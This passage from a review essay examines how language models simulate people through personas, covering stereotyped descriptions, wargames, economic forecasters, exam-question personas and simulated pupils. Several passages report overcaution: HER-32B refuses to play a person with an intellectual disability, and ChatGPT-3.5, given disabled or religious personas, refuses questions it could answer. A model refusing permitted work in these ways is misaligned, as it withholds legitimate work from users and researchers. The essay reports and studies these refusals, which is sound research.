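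Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with ones that Black and White Americans had written for an earlier study, of themselves and of an imagined self of another race. The models' descriptions had a higher percentage of words from published lists of stereotypes. Among the human texts, the descriptions of imagined Black selves contained the most stereotypes, which is some independent evidence that outsiders write differently about a group than its members do.

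The models used only the flattering or neutral words on those lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "criminal". That makes this kind of stereotype easy to miss. A filter for insults would not catch GPT-4's description of a Black woman whose eyes "sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience". One such description is harmless, and becomes a problem only when nearly all simulated Black women are described as strong and resilient.

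A self-description invites people to talk about who they are. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, asked what happens when the subject is something else. They define a *caricature* as an answer that exaggerates what is typical of the persona at the expense of the topic, and they measured it in GPT-4 as follows:

1. Collect 100 comments on a topic, such as computers, from the persona, and 100 from just "a person".
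2. Train a program to tell the two sets apart. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. Collect 100 comments from the persona with no topic given.
4. Find the words that distinguish the persona without a topic from the topic without a persona, and use their embeddings to define a line between the two.
5. See where the persona's comments on the topic fall on that line.

The score is (a − t)/(p − t), where a is the average similarity of those comments to the persona end of the line, t is the average for "a person" on the topic, and p is the average for the persona with no topic. A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's comments on computers, and a score of 1 means they read like the persona's comments when no topic is given. With invented values of −0.2 for t, 0.3 for p and 0.1 for a, the score is 0.6.

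In simulated forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. When asked to comment on computers, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity and activism. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced the most caricature, and narrow questions produced much less. Asking about something specific is therefore an easy precaution for researchers.

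The score uses no human text, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people would also bring up their identity more than others do. It can also miss a stereotype. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet women had some of the lowest scores.

### The same patterns in newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023, now several generations old, but later work has repeated parts of them. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared answers written by people with 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which are also no longer current. The models emphasized racial markers far more than people did and overused culturally coded language, again mostly in a flattering tone. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the result as minorities who are highly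 visible but less authentic.

Language models also still make members of the same group more alike than they really are. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) divided Americans into many small demographic groups and looked at their views on abortion. More than 95% of members agreed with each other in 40% of the groups in the real survey, compared with 80% of the groups when GPT-4 and Llama 405B simulated them.

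Some stereotypes in newer systems are unflattering. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) tested AI companions with racial personas. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than White male personas, and in openly available models, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher on aggression. The study's interviews show that a correct portrayal would be hard to define, because some of the 12 users rejected overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive replies.

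A model can also refuse to play a group. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the role-playing model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable people. It refused some other profiles on the grounds that their traits contradicted each other, which is itself a stereotype. In a silicon sample, such refusals would remove the people who don't fit expectations.

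### A name in place of a label

Lutz and colleagues ran the broadest test of Wang and colleagues' remedy, applying the marked-words method to five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They combined each of three ways of stating the identity (a label, a data-file format or a surname with a title) with each of three ways of giving the role (a direct instruction, the third person or an interview), and collected 100 texts for each prompt.

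The old stereotypes were still there with labels and direct instructions included. Marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", those for Asian women "petite" and "delicate", and those for Middle Eastern men "faith" and "hospitality". The marked words for nonbinary people of every ethnicity were largely about gender. Larger models did no better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the most marked words and the least variety, and the small OLMo-2-7B did best.

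Names and interviews both reduced the number of marked words in all five models. They also made the number more similar across groups. The table shows how much it varied between groups in self-descriptions, as a standard deviation calculated from the coefficients of Lutz and colleagues' regression.

| | Label, direct instruction | Name, direct instruction | Label, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.7 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
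| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 12.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The improvement is large, but a description with fewer marked words isn't necessarily more accurate. Lutz and colleagues assume that a model shouldn't distinguish self-descriptions by race or gender alone, and they compare the texts with each other rather than with human ones. A model whose output didn't reflect the group a name implied would therefore score very well. Something similar sometimes happened when a surname common among Black Americans led to a description of a French man, such as a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste.

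The survey questions, which do have human answers for comparison, support the same conclusion. For OLMo-2-7B, replacing the label with a name brought the answers no closer to the real ones. The interview format brought them closer only when the interview stated the identity outright. With a name, the average distance stayed at 0.14. A name seems to reduce stereotypes partly because it gives the model less information about the person's identity, which helps in a biography but makes it harder to match a group's poll answers.

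The groups' ranking also changed with the task. White personas' survey answers were the furthest from the real ones, at 0.15 to 0.16, and Black personas' were the closest, at 0.12. A lack of obvious stereotypes in one kind of text therefore does not indicate accuracy in another.

Models also associate names with particular ways of speaking. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had seven models match words from standard Dutch or Straattaal, a street language of mixed ethnic origin, with names that suggested people with or without a migration background. On a scale where 1 means every match follows the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.55. When the prompt explicitly named the ethnic categories and language varieties, the larger models scored close to 1.

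## National security experts and forecasters: profiles with no measurable effect

Labels for race, gender and party noticeably change a model's answers, often too much. In studies of national security experts and economic forecasters, however, profiles made almost no measurable difference. A missing effect is harder to interpret than an exaggerated difference between groups. The model may have ignored the profile, the study may have been too small to detect its influence, or real members of the profession may not differ in that way either.

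### A crisis near Taiwan

In a wargame, people take roles in an imaginary conflict and decide what to do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 experts play one in 48 teams. The experts had worked in academia, intelligence, the military or government. Each team played senior officials advising the American president in 2026, as Chinese militia boats harassed a US carrier group near Taiwan.

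The game has two moves:

1. The team sets the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI defence system. It can select several of seven options, from holding fire at all costs to firing at nearby Chinese vessels. The briefing varies how accurate the system is and how well its crew is trained.
2. The system has fired on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen, whatever the team recommended. The team chooses a response, such as diplomacy, cyber operations or an attack. China either tries to escalate the crisis or keeps to the status quo.

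The two moves offer 21 possible actions. Lamparth and colleagues ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and then stated the team's choices. Each of ten simulated six-player teams played the game under all eight combinations of conditions, which gave 80 games per configuration.

The prompt first told the model to simulate, as accurately as possible, a team of humans playing a wargame. It then described each player by attributes that the experts had reported in a survey, such as age, gender, education and expertise. The researchers sampled these attributes from the records of the first 107 experts, to keep combinations of age and experience realistic. The prompt then gave the same long briefing that the experts had received.

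GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the model and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose the action. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, the difference for an action that about half of the teams choose has to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant, so there could be sizeable gaps even where the model matched the experts. Although GPT-3.5 had the most matches, it fired at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did.

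### Pacifists and sociopaths

Lamparth and colleagues then changed the players' backgrounds, for example by replacing the realistic mix with a random one. No action became significantly more or less common in any of the three models. Even when they described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", they found no significant difference in either move for any model. They concluded that the models can't account for players' backgrounds.

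How much this rules out depends on how large an effect 80 games could reveal. For an action that half of the teams choose, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two configurations is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 80),

or about 15 points. A study of this size would need a true difference of about 22 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures treat the games as independent, although each simulated team played eight of them. To show that a profile changes such an action by less than 5 points either way, the researchers would have needed roughly 770 games per configuration, even if the observed difference was zero.

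The experiment did detect other influences. The briefing listed three priorities from the President, such as protecting American lives. Without them, GPT-3.5 changed how often it chose four of the actions, by 14 to 17 points each, and GPT-4 changed two by 24 points. All three models also reacted to China's behaviour in the second move, as the experts did. Because a few lines of text could measurably change the simulated decisions, it is more informative that the pacifist and sociopath profiles did not.

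The result for ordinary backgrounds is much weaker evidence, partly because changing the mix of players is a mild intervention. If military officers were 20 percentage points more likely than civilians to favour some action, raising their share of the players from 30% to 50% would increase average support by only 4 points, and 80 games would almost certainly be too few to detect that.

Lamparth and colleagues also don't report whether background changed the experts' own choices, so there is no human result to compare with the model's. If officers and academics make the same decisions, an accurate model should show no difference between them. The human data could hardly have settled this, because the experts decided as teams. Even if half of the 48 teams had been entirely military and half entirely civilian, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 28 percentage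 points.

The human teams do seem to have differed from one another in lasting ways. After aggressive choices in the first move, they acted aggressively in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% after de-escalatory choices. This could reflect who was on the team or a wish to stay consistent with the first decision, so it doesn't show that age, gender or profession mattered.

The extreme profiles are stronger evidence because they depend less on a human comparison. The words "strict pacifist" already describe how a person should behave, whereas nobody knows in advance how a 50-year-old analyst differs from a 35-year-old one in this game. Teams of pacifists and sociopaths ought to differ by far more than 22 points on whether to fire at boats. A real pacifist playing a defence official might still allow sailors to return fire, and the instruction to imitate humans accurately may have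 made both kinds of team behave more typically, but neither explanation is enough to account for how similar the teams were.

The experiment can't show at what stage the profiles lost their influence. The simulated players usually spoke once each and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Their published excerpts suggest that official roles did affect what individual players said. In one by GPT-4, the Deputy Secretary of State would prefer to hold fire at all costs, but gives way because this might not be practical. All six excerpts end with the team choosing to hold fire unless fired upon, and in five of them the team also lets the AI system select targets while a human decides whether to fire. A profile could therefore change what one player says without changing the team's decision.

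The models also chose fewer and less aggressive actions when they stated a team's decision directly, without first writing a discussion. The finding about backgrounds therefore applies to one format, in which a single model writes six people's lines and records their joint decision.

### A separate prompt for each player

Hogan and Brennen (2024) dispute the conclusion in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, based on a different format. In their system, Snow Globe, each player gets its own prompt and describes its plan freely instead of choosing from a menu. A model acting as moderator then combines the plans into an account of what happens next.

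In the simulation, two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, disputed a province. Each country's leader was either a "dove", who aimed to avoid war under any circumstances, or a "hawk", who put the nation's interests first even if that meant starting a war. The simulation ran 20 times for each combination.

| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
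| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one conflict and four could easily be chance, but the rise to fourteen is too large to be. So a profile can change the course of a simulated crisis, but these profiles are instructions about the decision itself. A player whose stated goal allows for starting a war has been told much more about what to do than one described as a sociopath, let alone one described as a 45-year-old with a doctorate. The two studies also differ in their scenarios and in how players respond, so separate prompts may not be what made the difference. Hogan and Brennen had no human players, so their result can't show whether real hawks and doves would have fought as often.

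The models in the study by Lamparth and colleagues did respond to the opponent, China, but not to the profiles of the players on their own side. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which has newer models play out nuclear crises, misreads this finding, citing the study as showing that models can't represent variation in "opponent characteristics". The 2026 paper also describes differences between models, such as an earlier finding that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this ruined them. If models have strong tendencies of their own, the choice of model could affect the results more than the profile does.

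The three models in the original wargame are several generations old. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six much newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with graduate students at American universities who had played four crisis simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

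In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases. Only three of the simulations had a second round, and there the rate fell to 16 to 33%. That is about what random picks would achieve, since each choice had three to six options and random picks would match 17 to 33% of the time. But only one group of students played each part, and another group might have disagreed with it nearly as often as the models did.

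The study also can't show whether a model could imitate an expert rather than a student, since it had no expert players and didn't vary the profiles. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran eight models through 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, with no human players. It recommends having policy students or experts play the same game with the same eight actions. Testing both groups, and giving the models a matching profile for each, would show whether the simulated gap between students and experts is the same size as the real one.

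### Forecasters who all agree

Economic forecasters offer a better test in one respect, because their real disagreement is on record. For its quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks around 40 of them to predict inflation, growth, unemployment and other figures. The European Central Bank runs a similar survey for the euro area.

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used public information to build profiles of the American panel's real members, including their degree, university, employer, job title and country of origin. They gave GPT-4o mini these profiles, the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The bank publishes the members' names but not who made which forecast, so the researchers could compare the real and simulated panels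 but not individual members with their simulated counterparts.

The simulated panel's median was more accurate than the human one for most variables. Its average error for unemployment a year ahead, for example, was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the human median. But the forecasts covered 1999 to 2023, and the model's training text described much of what happened in those years. As a check, Hansen and colleagues asked the model to recall past values instead of forecasting them. For real GDP, its recall errors were 38 times as large as its errors in forecasting the current quarter, which suggests that it wasn't forecasting from memory. But it recalled unemployment, consumer price inflation and the three-month Treasury rate about as accurately as it forecast them. For 2024, which came after the training text, the human median was often more accurate.

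Removing the profiles made little difference. Hansen and colleagues compared the errors with and without them for 22 variables at two horizons, and only 5 of the 44 differences were statistically significant. The errors were larger without profiles in 30 cases, smaller in 11 and the same in 3. Many of these variables move together, so the 44 cases are far from independent, but the pattern fits a small benefit better than no benefit. Removing both the panel's earlier forecasts and the current data reduced accuracy far more, making the error for current real GDP more than seven times as large.

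Accuracy is also an odd measure of a profile, because a simulated panel could have an excellent median forecast even if the disagreement among its members were uninformative. In a conference discussion of the paper under the same title, Paredes (2025) asked whether the personal characteristics capture real differences between forecasters or just add a structured bias. He also pointed out that disagreement among forecasters is informative for policy, for instance as a sign of uncertainty, and asked whether simulated disagreement could be read the same way.

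Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, measured accuracy and disagreement for the European survey. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economists in each of 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025, along with recent data and the central bank's latest press release. For comparison, they ran 100 forecasts per round without a description.

The profiles had no detectable effect on accuracy. The average errors differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). Judging by the test statistic, the data are hard to reconcile with a true difference above about 0.03 points, while the panels' typical errors were mostly between 0.1 and 1.3 points. The wargame left room for sizeable effects of background, but this result comes close to showing that the profiles made no practical difference to accuracy.

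The simulated economists also hardly disagreed with one another. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the forecasts for the following calendar year in the median survey round.

| | Human forecasters | Simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.243 | 0.041 |
| Inflation without energy, food, alcohol and tobacco | 0.242 | 0.045 |
| GDP growth | 0.257 | 0.048 |
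| Unemployment | 0.296 | 0.046 |

In a typical round, the middle half of the simulated panel gave the same number for each of these. The choice of profiles probably contributed to this. Iadisernia and Camassa started from a very large public collection and kept only neutral descriptions, discarding profiles of economists who were "optimistic about" growth or "skeptical of" a policy. The remaining profiles mostly state what a person studies. An interest in how European and American business cycles move together is no reason to expect higher inflation, and speciality may not make much difference to real economists' forecasts either. The experiment shows that neutral descriptions don't create a realistic panel, but it didn't test whether opinionated ones would.

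Profiles with a more obvious link to the forecast can change it. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), on the failure to predict the inflation of 2021, reports that senior and junior economist profiles produced systematically different forecasts. The paper calls this effect "real but superficial", because it comes from patterns in text and not from a change in economic beliefs. It deals with hindsight by subtracting one forecast from the other, which cancels the effect of knowing the outcome if that effect is the same for both. The effect may differ, since a profile could also change how much the model draws on information about the outcome.

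For the American panel, the evidence is mixed on whether simulated forecasts vary as much as human ones. Hansen and colleagues say in a summary of their work that the simulated panel reproduces the spread of the human one. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, looked at the published distributions and describe the simulated forecasts as visibly more concentrated in most quarters.

Graham and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, GPT-5.4. They used it to simulate 6,075 answers that chief financial officers of American companies gave between 2002 and 2025 when asked to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Each profile named the executive and the company and gave details such as the company's industry, revenue and number of employees. For executives answering the survey for the first time, the standard deviation of the simulated scores within a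 quarter was only 26% of that of the human scores.

The company profile again added almost nothing by itself. On 3,594 of the answers, a prompt with web search but no profile explained 9.5% of the variance in the executives' scores, and adding the profile raised this to 9.6%.

A narrow spread doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 misused the profiles. If the profiles explain only 7% of the variance in real answers, a simulator that correctly gives each person the average answer for their profile will have only √0.07, or 26%, of the human standard deviation. When the prompt also included the person's own answers from earlier surveys, the simulated spread rose to 90% of the human one, so the model could produce realistic disagreement when it had evidence of each person's views.

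## Experts and laypeople on exam questions

Giving a model the profile of an economist or executive hardly changed its forecasts, but nobody could say in advance how much it should have. Exam questions are a cleaner test because they have right answers, and real experts, laypeople and children differ widely in how many they can answer correctly.

A title such as "expert in law" could change a model's score in three ways. It could change the knowledge the model draws on. It could change how much effort the model puts into an answer, or whether it answers at all. Or it could change only the style, so that the same knowledge is expressed in technical or childish language. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

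### Impersonating experts and children

Early evidence suggested that language models can imitate differences in expertise. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave the open model Vicuna-13B questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were a certain person. For a computer science question, for example, this person was an expert in computer science, in another technical subject, or in an unrelated field. On average, the model scored highest as the matched expert and lowest as the unrelated one.

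The ranking shows that the title affected Vicuna's answers, but it doesn't show that the right title improved them. Salewski and colleagues compared the expert personas with neutral ones such as "student" and "average person", but not with a prompt that had no persona. The ranking would be the same if wrong titles lowered the model's scores and the right title didn't raise them.

They also had Vicuna play a game as people aged 2 to 60. In each of ten turns, the model chose between two slot machines with different average payouts. They described its choices with the formula

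P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U),

where Φ turns any number into a probability, V is how much better machine 1 has looked so far, and U is how much less certain its payout is than that of machine 2. A high β₁ means that the player sticks with what has worked, and a high β₂ means that the player tries the less familiar machine to learn about it. Between the ages of 2 and 20, β₁ rose, β₂ fell and the winnings grew. After 20, age had no significant effect on the winnings.

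Psychologists have found a similar pattern in real children. Style can't explain the result, because the model replied only "1" or "2". But no children played this version of the game, so the experiment tests the direction of the age difference and not its size.

In a third task, ChatGPT described 196 types of car in about 45 words each, without naming them, and a separate image-recognition program matched photographs to the descriptions. The program got about 4% right when ChatGPT simulated a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it simulated a 20-year-old. ChatGPT's stored knowledge of cars was the same both times, but as a 2-year-old it wrote about the sounds that cars make and left out the details that distinguish one type from another. A persona's age can therefore have a large effect on a score solely by changing what the language model writes.

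### The same questions without a title

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) made the missing comparison by testing nine open models on 2,410 MMLU questions, both with no role and with each of 162 roles. Most roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend.

Across the models, none of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. A role that matched the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with one that didn't. The gap between a simulated lawyer and a simulated doctor on law questions is therefore much smaller than the gap between real ones.

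Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but with 162 roles to choose from, luck alone could produce much of this gain. If each role had an independent 5% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 99.98% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also trained programs to pick the best role in advance, and most of these did little better than choosing at random.

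Titles have some effect beyond that of rewording the prompt. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases did in all seven models and on all five sets of questions.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) later reported a larger test of nine open models on 21,575 questions, on subjects from law to physics. Giving a model a general title, such as "expert in history", did not significantly improve its results compared with using no persona. Results improved slightly when another model wrote a very specific title for each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization".

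Luz de Araujo and colleagues also estimated how much each step up in a persona's qualifications adds:

- A more closely related field of expertise adds 0.2 percentage points.
- A higher level of education adds 0.7 points.
- A narrower specialism adds 0.8 points.

Five steps separate "uneducated" from a graduate education, so the difference across the whole range is about 3.5 points. The gap between real people on such questions would surely be many times as wide. Simulations thus greatly understate the difference between graduates and people without schooling, although they often exaggerate the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

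Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more. In the worst case, giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points. Depending on the model, at least one of the names or colours caused a significant drop in 14 to 59% of the tasks. The lower figure may be due to chance, since six independent tests, one per colour, would produce a false drop in about 14% of tasks, but the higher figure is well beyond that. A researcher who sees a simulated layperson lose a few points should therefore first check whether adding an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, causes as large a drop.

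### Where an expert role helps

Exam scores don't measure whether a title improves explanations or advice. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the answers from 1 to 5 with no indication of which prompt had produced them.

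| | No role | General expert title | Detailed role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

Giving the model an expert title changed its style but not its accuracy. Answers in a detailed role were longer and had more technical terms and warnings, which a judge could easily mistake for depth. Averaged over all the ratings, the detailed role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, such as one from a worried patient with chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), and clearly lower on requests to explain something (4.32 against 4.44).

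In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) also found that expert personas help on some tasks and hurt on others. The personas improved answers that depended on format or tone. A model judge scored extracting information from a text 0.65 points higher with a persona, and coding 0.65 points lower. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

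In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given the persona of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, which would explain why longer personas did more damage. They didn't test this mechanism directly.

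The largest gain from a professional title is in medicine. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor or seek emergency care. Giving the models the title "Emergency Department physician" or "nurse" raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

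If the titles had given the models more medical knowledge, both groups of patients should have benefited. A simpler explanation is that the role of emergency doctor lowers the model's threshold for sending people to hospital without adding expertise. Sending them is usually right for a suspected stroke but usually wrong for a minor complaint. Changing the threshold can still be valuable in an emergency department, where the mix of patients is known.

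Expert prompts have also helped on exam questions when they included true information about the question, not just "You are an expert." Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, told four models each question's clinical subject, such as trauma, and its certification level. This improved accuracy by up to 2.05% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

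### Personas that decline to answer

Demographic labels have changed exam scores much more than expert titles have. In *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), four models answered questions from 24 collections, on subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and programming, as 19 different personas. When someone asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, it rejected the idea. When it played a physically disabled person, its accuracy was 33% lower than when it played an able-bodied one. (This and the other drops in the study are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as 33%.)

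Refusals to answer made up 58% of the model's errors when it was given the persona of a disabled person and 49% when it was given that of a religious person, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. As a disabled person, for example, the model refused a legal question with the words "I am unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research".

Suppose a persona gets 50 of 100 questions right, and 58% of its 50 errors are refusals. It refused 29 questions and answered 21 incorrectly, so it was right on 50 of the 71 it answered, or 70%. Most of its apparent lack of knowledge would be unwillingness to answer, unless the refused questions were also the hardest.

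Gupta and colleagues found further evidence that the model still had the knowledge. When they changed "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, and made similar changes for other subjects, the gap shrank considerably. An expert title can therefore raise a score that another label has lowered, even though it adds little to a model without a label. Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, had little or no effect.

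Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because on college mathematics questions that ChatGPT-3.5 answered under both profiles, it was still 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. One of the three prompts also told the model to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of the persona, which encourages guessing about them. But a physical disability doesn't make a person know less law, so a simulation that shows such a gap has reproduced a prejudice about disabled people. The scores didn't follow every stereotype, however, since the persona of a woman had the highest overall accuracy.

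The effect was already weaker in GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable of the four models. In that model, 42% of the tested personas had a significant drop on at least one collection, compared with 80% or 100% in ChatGPT-3.5, depending on the version.

*DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) looked for it in eight later or smaller open models, using 1,000 school mathematics problems. The baseline prompt described "a helpful American assistant", and each of the others added one group to that description. The table shows the number of correct answers for some of them.

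| | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 302 | 258 | 602 | 597 |
| Physically disabled | 165 | 218 | 601 | 597 |
| Asian | 210 | 224 | 599 | 592 |
| Jewish | 214 | 219 | 600 | 591 |
| White | 270 | 243 | 596 | 590 |

The two large models hardly show the effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, no group differed from the baseline by more than 13 questions in 1,000, although Yin and Huang found that real group names still changed its scores more than random strings of letters did. The smallest Llama lost nearly half of its correct answers when answering as a disabled person. It also lost about 30% when answering as an Asian or Jewish person, although common stereotypes would predict the opposite for mathematics. In weak models, some of the loss therefore seems to come from having a group label at all, regardless of stereotypes about the group.

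A ranking of personas by score can also be an artifact of the set-up. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on five open models in 48 settings that varied the persona wording, question format and output randomness. In every model, the best and worst personas changed between a stable setting and an unstable one.

Individual answers changed more than total scores did. For Qwen2.5-14B, two settings differed by an average of only 1.6 points in accuracy. But of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 47% correctly in all 48. This is a strict standard, since a persona with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would get it right in all 48 only 62% of the time. Even so, a researcher should check that a gap between two personas appears under several prompts before calling it a stereotype.

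The newer tests suggest that large drops are mostly a problem of older and smaller models. In further support, Yang and colleagues found that their demographic profiles barely changed the answers to common-sense questions. But these later tests don't cover the strongest models of 2026, and most used milder instructions than Gupta and colleagues did.

### Training on answers that a program can check

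Many newer models learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Some smaller models instead learned from the written reasoning of a larger model trained this way.

Hu and colleagues tested two such smaller models, which had learned from DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert matched to the subject helped no more than a random one. The researchers attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger more of the reasoning that the models were trained to do. If so, the meaning of the expert's title hardly mattered.

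Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, examined how this kind of training changes the gap between personas. They trained several versions of one model and tested each on hard mathematics problems under 16 personas, including experts, people with different levels of education and people in various jobs.

| | Worst persona | Best persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.6% | 46.0% | 17.4 points |
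| Standard training on checked answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 15.6 points |
| The same training with varied personas in the prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 7.6 points |

Standard training narrowed the gap only slightly. Adding personas to the training prompts more than halved it, and a simple model by Oh and colleagues explains why. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), under every persona, where a smaller β lets the training change the model more. Suppose the factor is 20 and two personas start at 30% and 60% accuracy. Their odds rise from 0.43 to 8.6 and from 1.5 to 30, which gives accuracies of about 90% and 97%, so the difference between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 7.

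Standard training also made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Its score on a role-playing test fell from 3.19 to 3.06, while the version trained with varied personas reached 3.41. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B both wrote solutions in the role of a kindergartener. A judge model found Llama's solutions more childlike in 50% of cases and those of Qwen, which had learned from checked answers, more childlike in 33%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the two models differ in much else besides their training.

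The version trained with varied personas was the best at playing a role and the least affected by the role when solving problems. This is useful for getting correct answers in any persona's voice, but not for simulating a kindergartener, who should get these problems wrong.

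## Schoolchildren and students: simulating people who know less

A teacher who tries out a test on simulated pupils needs them to get some questions wrong. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, checked whether simulated pupils do this, using answers from 2,359 real Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The real pupils picked short texts that interested them and each answered about 30 questions, nearly all multiple choice or true-or-false. Reading tests suit this purpose because the text supplies most of what a reader needs, so the simulation depends less on what a ten-year-old knows about the world.

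Six models answered the same questions as 1,198 of the pupils. They were prompted to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and the prompt included the sentence "The student may not always answer correctly." The remaining pupils were compared with these 1,198 to measure how much two groups of real children differ.

| | Average score | Distance from the real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% | – |
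| The other half of the real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

GPT-5.4 matched the pupils less closely than the weaker GPT-4o-mini did, and Gemini-3.7-Flash matched them less closely than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian changed the two tested models' scores by less than half a point.

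The distance in the last column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares two distributions of scores, P and Q, with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

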